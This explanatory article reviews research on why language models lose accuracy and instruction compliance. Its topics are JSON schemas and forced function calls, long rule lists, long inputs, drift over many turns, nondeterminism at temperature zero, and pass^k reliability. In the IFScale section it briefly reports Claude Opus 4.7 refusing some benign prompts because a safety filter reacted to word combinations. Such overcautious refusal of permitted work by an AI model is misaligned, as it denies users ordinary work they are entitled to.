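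On 133 harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that chance could explain. With extended thinking, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points.

### Forcing an answer through a function call

Developers sometimes define a function just to receive the final answer and force the model to call it. On the hard maths problems this was the worst method that Fan tested with GPT-4o-mini:

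| Method | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When forced to call the function, the model wrote the arguments without writing out any working first. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o also did poorly when the prompt told it to return only an `answer` field. It scored 17%, and adding a `reasoning` field raised this to 59%.

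These results matter less for an ordinary required call. In the Boston example, the model only has to copy the city's name into the weather tool's argument. The risk is greater when the model has to calculate the argument, such as the amount of a partial refund.

### No effect in 43 of 48 cases

Short schemas that leave room for reasoning may have little effect on a capable model's answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. In every format, the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, and they kept the prompts as similar as possible. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases.

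The 48 cases are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged against two thresholds for statistical significance. The format had an effect in three of them, and one of those was an improvement, with YAML raising the score on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove there was no effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, but the test was too small to distinguish even this difference from chance. GPT-4o also scored above 90% in free text on three of the eight tasks, which left little room for a difference. Smaller models were more sensitive to the format, with effects in 7 of 24 cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resistant.

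Yuan and colleagues also tested function calling, and the format usually had no effect there either. Function calling gave better answers than format instructions on five of the eight tasks. These results are very different from GPT-4o-mini's 10%, probably because the tasks were easier for the model and the format included a place for reasoning.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

A model that has already written out its working can more or less copy the result into the answer field, while one that hasn't must produce the result in a few tokens. Asking for a format seems to make models write out less of their working. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most.

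The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. This was enough for all four models in Fan's tests, but the open models that Lee and colleagues tested still lost accuracy with formats that had a reasoning section before the answer.

A more thorough separation uses two calls. The model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call converts the answer to the required format. For the open models, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. The second call can also introduce copying errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

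Switching on a model's thinking mode has a similar effect in one call, because the format applies only to the visible answer. It improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11, and it didn't help with writing quality. It also uses more tokens, so the token limit has to allow for them.

Fan tried a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in prose and then convert the solution to JSON in the same response. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON in that prompt was also much shorter than the original schema. Haiku did just as well with another fairly short schema and no separate reasoning phase, so the shorter schema may explain Haiku's recovery.

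Developers who run their own serving software have a cheaper option. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely and turn on the mask only when it would otherwise end its response. The model then has to add a JSON object with the final answer, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens. On school maths, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% this way, compared with 74.7% when a second model extracted the answer and 48.9% with the format enforced from the start.

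Accuracy on school maths fell by more than 30% when an opening brace could also trigger the mask, because the mask sometimes cut the reasoning short.

Some agents, like the one Li, Zhang and Lv repaired, already work in two stages to keep their tools available. These agents can reason freely in the first stage without an extra call.

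## Why do models drop instructions as rules and conversations grow?

A model that can return correct JSON may still fail to do so when the prompt contains fifty other rules, or when the user asked for JSON forty messages ago. The number of rules, the length of the input, the length of the answer and the number of turns in the conversation can all grow, and they usually grow together. After an hour, a support agent has more rules to follow, more text to read and more of its own writing in the conversation, so any of these could be the cause if it begins to ignore instructions.

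### The arithmetic of many rules

Some of the decline comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 50 rules in a prompt only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 95%, it would have to follow each rule 99.9% of the time.

Real models do worse than this because they also become less reliable on each rule as others are added. GPT-4o met 94% of requirements when Harada and colleagues gave it one at a time, but 85% when they gave it ten at once. Multiplication predicts the result well only if it starts from the lower rate:

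| Basis | Answers that meet all ten requirements |
|---|---|
| Success rate with one requirement (0.94¹⁰) | 54% |
| Success rate with ten requirements (0.85¹⁰) | 20% |
| Measured | 21% |

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found the same pattern in newer models. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that code can check. On average, each added rule lowered the success rate per rule by about 8% of its previous value:

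```
success rate per rule, with k rules = 72% × 0.922^(k - 1)
```

GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it met all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Failures on different rules were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also tends to fail an acrostic rule, which requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word.

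Some of the low scores may instead come from missing answer tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time. When a response lacked them, the checker scored all of it, including any stray reasoning, which could break several rules at once.

Some kinds of rule suffered much more than others:

| Rule | Success rate alone | Average with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
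| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Form an acrostic | 99% | 50% |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Vasileva concludes that compliance drops fastest for rules a model has to track throughout its answer. Rules can also make each other harder to follow, even when they don't contradict each other. Kutomanov points to a striking case in Harada and colleagues' data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it also had to follow five other style rules. Such results don't show how much of the drop comes from a limit in the model and how much from a harder task.

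In Vasileva's tests, telling models to plan their answers first made no consistent difference. Having them check and revise their answers afterwards raised the share of fully correct answers by 0 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) presents IFScale, the best-known test of long rule lists. The model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When asked to include 500, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

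The decline took three shapes. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words, then fell off. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly, then levelled off at a low score. At high counts, most errors were omitted words rather than words in the wrong form.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a new run of the test. Three of the old models produced much the same curves, but the newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

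Some of the newer models also failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to certain combinations of words. With more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

There is no single number of rules that a model can follow. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, overstates the results when it takes them as evidence that developers can now put thousands of instructions in one file. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them, and the same model, GPT-5.5, failed most of Vasileva's prompts with seven mixed rules. The difference is probably in the kind of rule. Once a report contains the word "revenue", nothing the model writes later can undo that, but one extra paragraph at the end breaks a rule about the number of paragraphs.

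### How to present a list of rules

Developers often try to improve compliance by reformatting a long list or moving it. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested both with 4,800 short essays. Five rules were always present, including a word range, a paragraph count and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays with no violations:

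| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay. If Sonnet 5 had kept following each rule as reliably as its score with ten rules implies, it would have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the task itself, since every additional required word had to fit into an essay of limited length.

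Eliav tested rules written as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. The placement of the rules mattered more, but its effect depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Sonnet showed no clear difference.

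In one case, Gemini's compliance with 40 rules was 18 points lower when they were written as prose than when they were in plain text. Many of its responses to the prose version contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. A developer can find such problems by testing a few layouts, but cutting the number of rules is likely to help much more. Qi and colleagues also advise against very long instructions and suggest splitting the task.

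### Separating the number of rules from length

Kutomanov's word-substitution test varies the number of rules without changing the kind of task. The model gets a meaningless text of common nouns, along with rules such as `lake -> stone`, which tells it to replace every "lake" with "stone". Each rule applies to a different word, so the rules can't conflict, and a program can determine the correct answer at every position.

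So far Kutomanov has published results for one model, GPT-4o mini (2024), across 642,430 replacements. The table shows how each kind of load changed the odds of a correct replacement, where odds of 99 to 1 mean a 99% success rate.

| Change | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | About 35% lower |
| Rule near the end of a list of 128, compared with the first rule | About 65% lower |
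| Text twice as long, beyond about 270 words | About 80% lower early in the answer |
| Word twice as far into the answer, late in the answer | About 93% lower |

The number of rules therefore mattered less than the length of the text and the position in the answer. Whichever of length and position was more limiting largely determined the result, so their effects didn't simply add up. The model also did much worse when the rules required replacing every word than when they required replacing only a few.

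Kutomanov summarises the results for GPT-4o mini as an "instruction capacity" of about 37 or 38 rules at a 95% success rate, or 18 to 19 if every word needs replacing. The capacity is the number of rules at which the penalties for all of them add up to the model's margin above 95%. A single replacement is subject to only two of these penalties, one for the length of the list and one for that rule's place in it, so the 95% isn't the share of replacements the model gets right with 37 rules. Under the same ideal conditions, the paper's formulas put that share above 99.9%. The capacity may become useful for comparing models, but it isn't a safe limit for the length of a prompt.

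### Longer inputs

A model can't follow a rule that it fails to find in a long prompt, and finding the rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Most research on long inputs tests whether models can find facts. Older models often failed to do this even when the input was well within their advertised length limits. In NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no key words with the relevant passage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

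Newer models do better. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional places, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. All five models recalled almost everything from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, but their scores diverged on longer inputs. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly when the entries were in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 90% or above.

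When the models failed, they declined to answer and rarely made things up. When a question contained a false claim about an entry, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time with the shortest input and 79% with the longest. In an agent, a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong value.

Asking a model to process many items at once can cause a sharper drop. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models batches of items, such as film reviews, that the models handled well one at a time. Performance fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger batches.

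### Longer answers

In about a third of Kutomanov's requests, GPT-4o mini skipped lines, merged them or stopped before the end of the text. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about 11. The number of rules made no difference after controlling for length and the share of replaced words. An agent that has to copy 500 records into JSON may therefore make the same errors even if its only rule is to copy them exactly.

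Compliance also declines in ordinary writing tasks. LongGenBench, which Kutomanov also reviews, tests whether models can write a very long text, such as a diary, with required facts in specific entries. Compliance fell noticeably after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, wrote 94% of the required sections when asked for 16,000 tokens but only 66% when asked for 32,000. About 45% of the long answers in the test degenerated into repetition.

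### A format rule and a demanding task

The content of the answer also matters. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took prompts from IFEval, each with its own writing task and a format rule, and added a second task. The table shows how often three models, all from 2024 or 2025, followed the format rule:

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
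| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |

Rules about the end of the answer were among the easiest to disrupt. Adding one maths problem cut DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase by 50 percentage points. It cut Llama's success rate at writing the answer as JSON by the same amount, although o4-mini's rose slightly. Bans on commas or particular words were hardly affected. Mittal compares this pattern with how people often forget an intention they have to carry out later, but the analogy doesn't explain why it happens. The individual figures are rough because each type of rule was tested with only six prompts.

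Some of these failures may simply reflect how the checker scores responses. If a prompt says to end the essay with a certain phrase and then adds a maths problem, the model may end the essay correctly and put the solution after it. The checker would count this as a failure, although the model arguably did what the prompt said.

Mittal also reports that format rules reduced accuracy in maths. On single problems, a format rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. This is a fairer estimate of the effect than the reported fall from 93% to 27%, which compares single problems without a format rule to sets of three problems with a format rule.

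### Repeating the instructions

Repeating instructions near the end of the prompt often helps. Mittal put the format rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a reminder of it. Compliance rose to 90–100%, even with five maths problems.

The reminder may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompts also left out the original writing task. The model had less to do and only one answer to format, which could account for why it usually did better with the reminder than it had with no added task.

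MMMT-IF, another test in Kutomanov's review, gives cleaner evidence. Models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, while the user added up to six rules about the form of the answers. The average share of rules followed fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the average by 22.3 points. The rules were the same, so much of the difficulty must have come from finding them in the conversation.

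### Conversations and format drift

In format drift, a model gradually stops following a required format over a long answer or conversation. An assistant might return only JSON for twenty messages, then add a short greeting before the object, and eventually reply in prose.

Compliance can fall within three turns. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn dialogues in eight languages, adding one new rule in each of the second and third turns. All 14 models did worse with each turn, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% on the first to 70.7% on the third. The models increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier. But the number of rules also grew with each turn, so the test can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of more rules.

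*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rules and the length of the conversation separately. It simulated 50-turn conversations using rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". It tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every rule in force at that turn.

| Rules | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for Gemini |
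|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The first row shows drift without any increase in the number of rules. The 63% drop is partly due to those conversations starting with one rule and ending with three. But even with all three rules in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. A developer who knows all the rules in advance should therefore give them all at the start.

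In a separate check, the judge model that scored the answers rejected 11.5% of compliant answers by mistake. A constant error rate would lower scores equally at every turn, so it couldn't cause a decline. The judge could have caused the decline only if it wrongly rejected more of the later answers, which is less likely because it assessed each turn separately.

The steady decline in accuracy means that something accumulates over the conversation, because accuracy would stay flat if each answer had the same independent chance of breaking a rule. For example, if lapses were permanent, a 0.6% chance of a new one at each turn would be enough to produce the 26% drop.

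Models can also do worse in conversations because information arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks given in one complete message with the same tasks revealed over several, where performance was 39% lower on average. According to *From Turn 1 to Turn 10*, a summary by the software company Maxim AI, the researchers ran each task ten times under each condition. Scores near the top of the range fell by only about 15%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This means the models could often still do the task, but much less consistently.

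The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and concerns incomplete requests more than standing rules, but its explanation may apply to both. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer even after the user supplied those details.

### Position in the prompt

One proposed reason models drop instructions is where the instructions appear in the input. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens in a prompt are available at every later step. Many models recall information best from the beginning or end of a long input and worst from the middle.

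Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) reproduced this in *Lost in the Middle* by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall whole lists tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks recalled the middle worst.

Two further experiments suggest that the models' design contributes to this preference. An older type of network that also processes text from left to right favoured the start of the list, while T5, which can process the whole input in both directions, did not. Many models also direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens contain. Disrupting this pattern removed the preference for the start.

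This is good causal evidence for small models that recall lists, but it is less certain that the same effect explains dropped rules. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model recalled the lists almost perfectly, and the training mainly affected the order in which it recalled the items.

Tests with actual instructions give mixed results on whether order matters. Vasileva found almost no effect with up to 12 rules, and in Kutomanov's data models followed the first eight rules about equally well. In IFScale, models favoured early keywords most strongly when the list had 150 to 200 of them, and much less when it had over 300. GPT-4o mini did worst on the last rules in Kutomanov's lists, even though they were closest to the text, whereas some Llama models in an earlier study favoured late keywords. Putting the most important rule first is therefore reasonable in a long list but unlikely to matter in a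 short one.

### Interference from earlier instructions

A model may also find an instruction but confuse it with a similar one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on a stream of changing entries, such as "visual art: impressionism" followed later by "visual art: baroque". The models were then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

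With three values per category, the models recalled both the first and the latest value correctly about 94% of the time. With 300, they recalled the first value 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. When they got the latest value wrong, 56% of their wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, and almost none were made up. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not reliably better with the latest. Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the two almost equally well, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

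Longer streams also make the input longer, but length alone can't explain the errors. In an earlier experiment of this kind by Wang and Sun, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46, even though the input stayed the same length.

Interference could also occur when a user replaces an instruction, such as by asking for Celsius and later for Fahrenheit, because both requests stay in the prompt. In SEQUOR, accuracy returned to its initial level as soon as a new rule replaced the first, which suggests that a single replacement does little immediate harm. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first rule, as we would expect if the old rule interfered.

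### The model's own answers as examples

Another possible cause of the faster decline is that earlier answers can act as few-shot examples. When a new rule is introduced, the conversation already contains several answers that followed the old one. Each lapse then adds another bad example. If an assistant once writes "Here is the weather:" before its JSON, that answer becomes part of the next prompt and makes the same opening more likely.

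This would explain why drift accumulates and why a fresh instruction can temporarily reverse it. It also fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models rely too heavily on their own early attempts. But the evidence is indirect, because longer conversations also move the original instruction further back and add more text that competes with it.

A better test would continue the same conversation from two versions of the history, one with the model's real answers and one with every lapse corrected but the length about the same. If the model kept to the format only after the corrected history, its own earlier answers would be the likely cause of the drift. If it drifted equally after both, distance or interference would be a better explanation.

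## Why does the same request give different results?

A model's own earlier answers may explain why its format drifts within a conversation, but not why two new conversations with the same request turn out differently. An assistant may look up the weather in Boston and return clean JSON at nine o'clock, then skip the lookup at ten, although nobody has edited its instructions. Three kinds of variation can cause this:

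| Source | What varies | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The tokens that the server draws | Temperature zero, where the provider allows it |
| Numerical differences | Tiny rounding errors in the model's scores | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Small changes in the prompt | The request itself | No server setting |

### Random sampling

In the earlier example of token scores, the model started a tool call 71% of the time at temperature 1, so nearly three requests in ten would miss the required lookup. Temperature zero would prevent these misses, but only because the token that starts the tool call was the most likely one.

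Developers can't always choose the temperature. For *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at temperature 1 because its API requires that value. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero where they could, but had to leave reasoning models at their providers' default settings.

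### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text. The cause is rounding. Computers store fractions and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that kept three digits would get two answers to the same sum:

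```
(1000 + 4) + 4  ->  1000 + 4  ->  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  ->  1000 + 8  ->  1010
```

Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer, zero.

A model computes its token scores from a very large number of such additions. According to Thinking Machines, the software that runs language models normally combines the parts of each sum in a fixed order. The company therefore rejects the common explanation that output varies because a graphics processor's many cores finish their parts in an unpredictable order. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

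The number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, varies. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Their requests don't leak into the answer, but their number can affect the last digits of the model's scores. Usually this makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the rest. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied, as in this invented example:

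| Next token | Score on a quiet server | Score on a busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tag of a tool call | 3.0001 | 2.9999 |
| `The` | 3.0000 | 3.0000 |
| Token taken at temperature zero | Opening tag | `The` |

The model then continues from whichever token the server picked, so one response contains a weather lookup and the other doesn't. At temperature zero, the difference in scores determines whether the model calls the tool, while at temperature 1 the same difference would change the probability of a call by less than 0.01 percentage points.

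### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

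Both birthplaces are correct, and most readers wouldn't care which one they got. But a program that copied the birthplace into a database would store two different values for the same person. Short outputs probably vary less than long ones, since a call to the weather tool is much shorter than the 102 tokens that all the answers shared. But an agent that makes dozens of calls has many more chances to produce a different result. The experiment used only one prompt, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about other tasks.

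To fix the problem, the company rewrote the calculations in vLLM so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the server slower, as the company found when it generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with a smaller Qwen3 model:

| Version of vLLM | Time |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| Fixed order of additions | 55 seconds |
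| Fixed order, with one calculation improved | 42 seconds |

The better version took about 60% longer than standard vLLM. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown could shrink. Developers can install such a fix only on their own servers, and a different processor or a new software version may still change the results.

### The same mistake every time

Output can be reproducible and still be wrong. In tests by Galeone and colleagues, GPT-4o at temperature zero put its JSON in a code fence every time, so a strict parser rejected every answer. A test that checked only whether the answers had the same format as each other would have given the model a perfect score.

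Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing randomness makes agents more dependable. Their agents operated a desktop computer in OSWorld, a test made up of ordinary tasks in office programs, browsers and the like. Three open models attempted each task three times at their normal settings, then three times at temperature zero with a fixed order of additions:

| Model | Average success, normal | Average success, fixed | All three runs succeeded, normal | All three runs succeeded, fixed |
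|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models became more dependable and one became less so. This mixed result makes sense because temperature zero commits a model to one path through each task, and that path may be a bad one.

Something outside the model must also have changed between runs, perhaps the timing of the programs or what appeared on the screen, because the two "fixed" columns differ. If nothing had changed, each model would have solved a task either three times or not at all, and the columns would match. In a separate test, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's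 barely changed.

### Small changes in the prompt

Users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. "Is it raining in Boston?" and "Boston weather, please" are different sequences of tokens, so they can lead to different outputs even on a server that always returns the same output for the same input.

By 2024, several research groups had shown that models' scores can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. One group called for tests to use several prompts per task, and another studied how models perform with the worst wording. Dong and colleagues applied the idea to instruction following in IFEval++, which adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A model passes each set of ten only if it meets the requirements in every prompt.

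Each prompt has nine variants. Three only rephrase the original, three add a harmless extra requirement that the test doesn't score, and three change a detail of the requirement or the task, such as asking for a blog post of "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words".

| Prompts that the model must pass | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
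| Original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Original and three with a changed detail | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% |

GPT-5's relative drop of 18.3% was the smallest among 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for the smallest Qwen3 model.

These drops overstate the effect of wording. A model that passed every prompt 95.9% of the time, regardless of phrasing, would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. GPT-5 runs at temperature 1, so it would also have failed sometimes if given the original prompt ten times. Only a test like that could show how much the wording added. Many of the variants are also harder. For example, "around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400".

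A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence that trivial changes matter. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and changed only the number, in steps of ten. When they changed "at most 600" to "at most 610", Qwen3-8B failed many of the prompts. Task difficulty can't explain the failures, because the second limit is looser.

Asking a model in advance whether it will follow a particular wording doesn't help much. Qwen3-8B's confidence ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating the prompts it would follow from those it wouldn't. A probe of the model's internal activity did better but was still far from reliable.

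Agents are sensitive to wording too. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each task's instructions five ways, and some models lost much more accuracy than others. But most models coped well when tools timed out, returned errors or changed the format of their data. This contrast, which the researchers find counterintuitive, may arise because an agent gets a warning when a tool returns an error but not when it misreads an instruction.

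Rephrasing had a larger effect in GAIA, a test of open-ended research questions, than in τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. An airline agent can take few valid actions, while an agent that misreads a research question can spend many steps searching for the wrong thing.

A provider might also change a model or the server it runs on without changing the model's name. Fan suspected this when Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with a long schema dropped between batches, but couldn't confirm it. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, which summarizes work by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch declines that might otherwise go unnoticed. Recording the exact model version and settings each time would make the cause of a decline easier to find.

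### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or all tasks occasionally. Two measures help to separate these cases. If p is the agent's chance of completing a particular task in one run, and the runs are independent, then

```
pass@k = average over all tasks of 1 - (1 - p)^k    (at least one of k runs succeeds)
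pass^k = average over all tasks of p^k              (all k runs succeed)
```

Researchers have long used pass@k to test models that write code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 as part of τ-bench. The table compares two imaginary agents with the same average:

| Agent | One run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes every task 90% of the time | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
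| Always completes 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to work with because a developer can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The first agent might fail at any task, and it will probably fail at least once in eight attempts.

Because agents with the same average can differ this much, researchers have to run each task repeatedly to measure pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, they count how many of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

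```
estimate of pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
C(a, b) = number of ways to choose b runs from a
```

An agent with nine successes in ten runs has 36 fully successful pairs out of 45, so its pass^2 for that task is 80%.

Pass@k is useful when a person or a program can recognise a good answer and discard the others, because it shows what retries could achieve. For an agent that issues refunds without supervision, pass^k is closer to what customers experience.

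### Computer tasks run ten times

The gap between the two measures can be large. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its results varied between runs on about 42% of them.

In a separate set of three runs, the same agent solved an average of 57.6% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have solved only 0.4% of them ten times in a row. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks, although it solved many tasks on some runs and failed them on others.

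Some of the inconsistency came from instructions that the agent could reasonably interpret in different ways. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewrites relied on the grading code, which ordinary users don't have. But developers usually know what result they want and can put it in the prompt.

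Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's average success almost as much, from 57.6% to 68.1%, so they made the agent better overall, not just more consistent.

### 507 business tasks, twenty times each

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a larger test of repeated success. The test has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. In one task, a traveller wants a quiet hotel room, and the agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. A program then compares the database with the expected result. A few tasks also use a judge model to check the agent's final message.

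Each model attempts every task 20 times, with a fresh copy of the database each time. The table uses results from a follow-up post, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
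| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude passed all 20 runs on nearly twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than either model, but far fewer in all 20 runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the test, reports that Kimi-K3 passed all 20 runs on 17.6% of tasks, not the 13.4% that these counts imply, but that is still well below the rates for the other two models.

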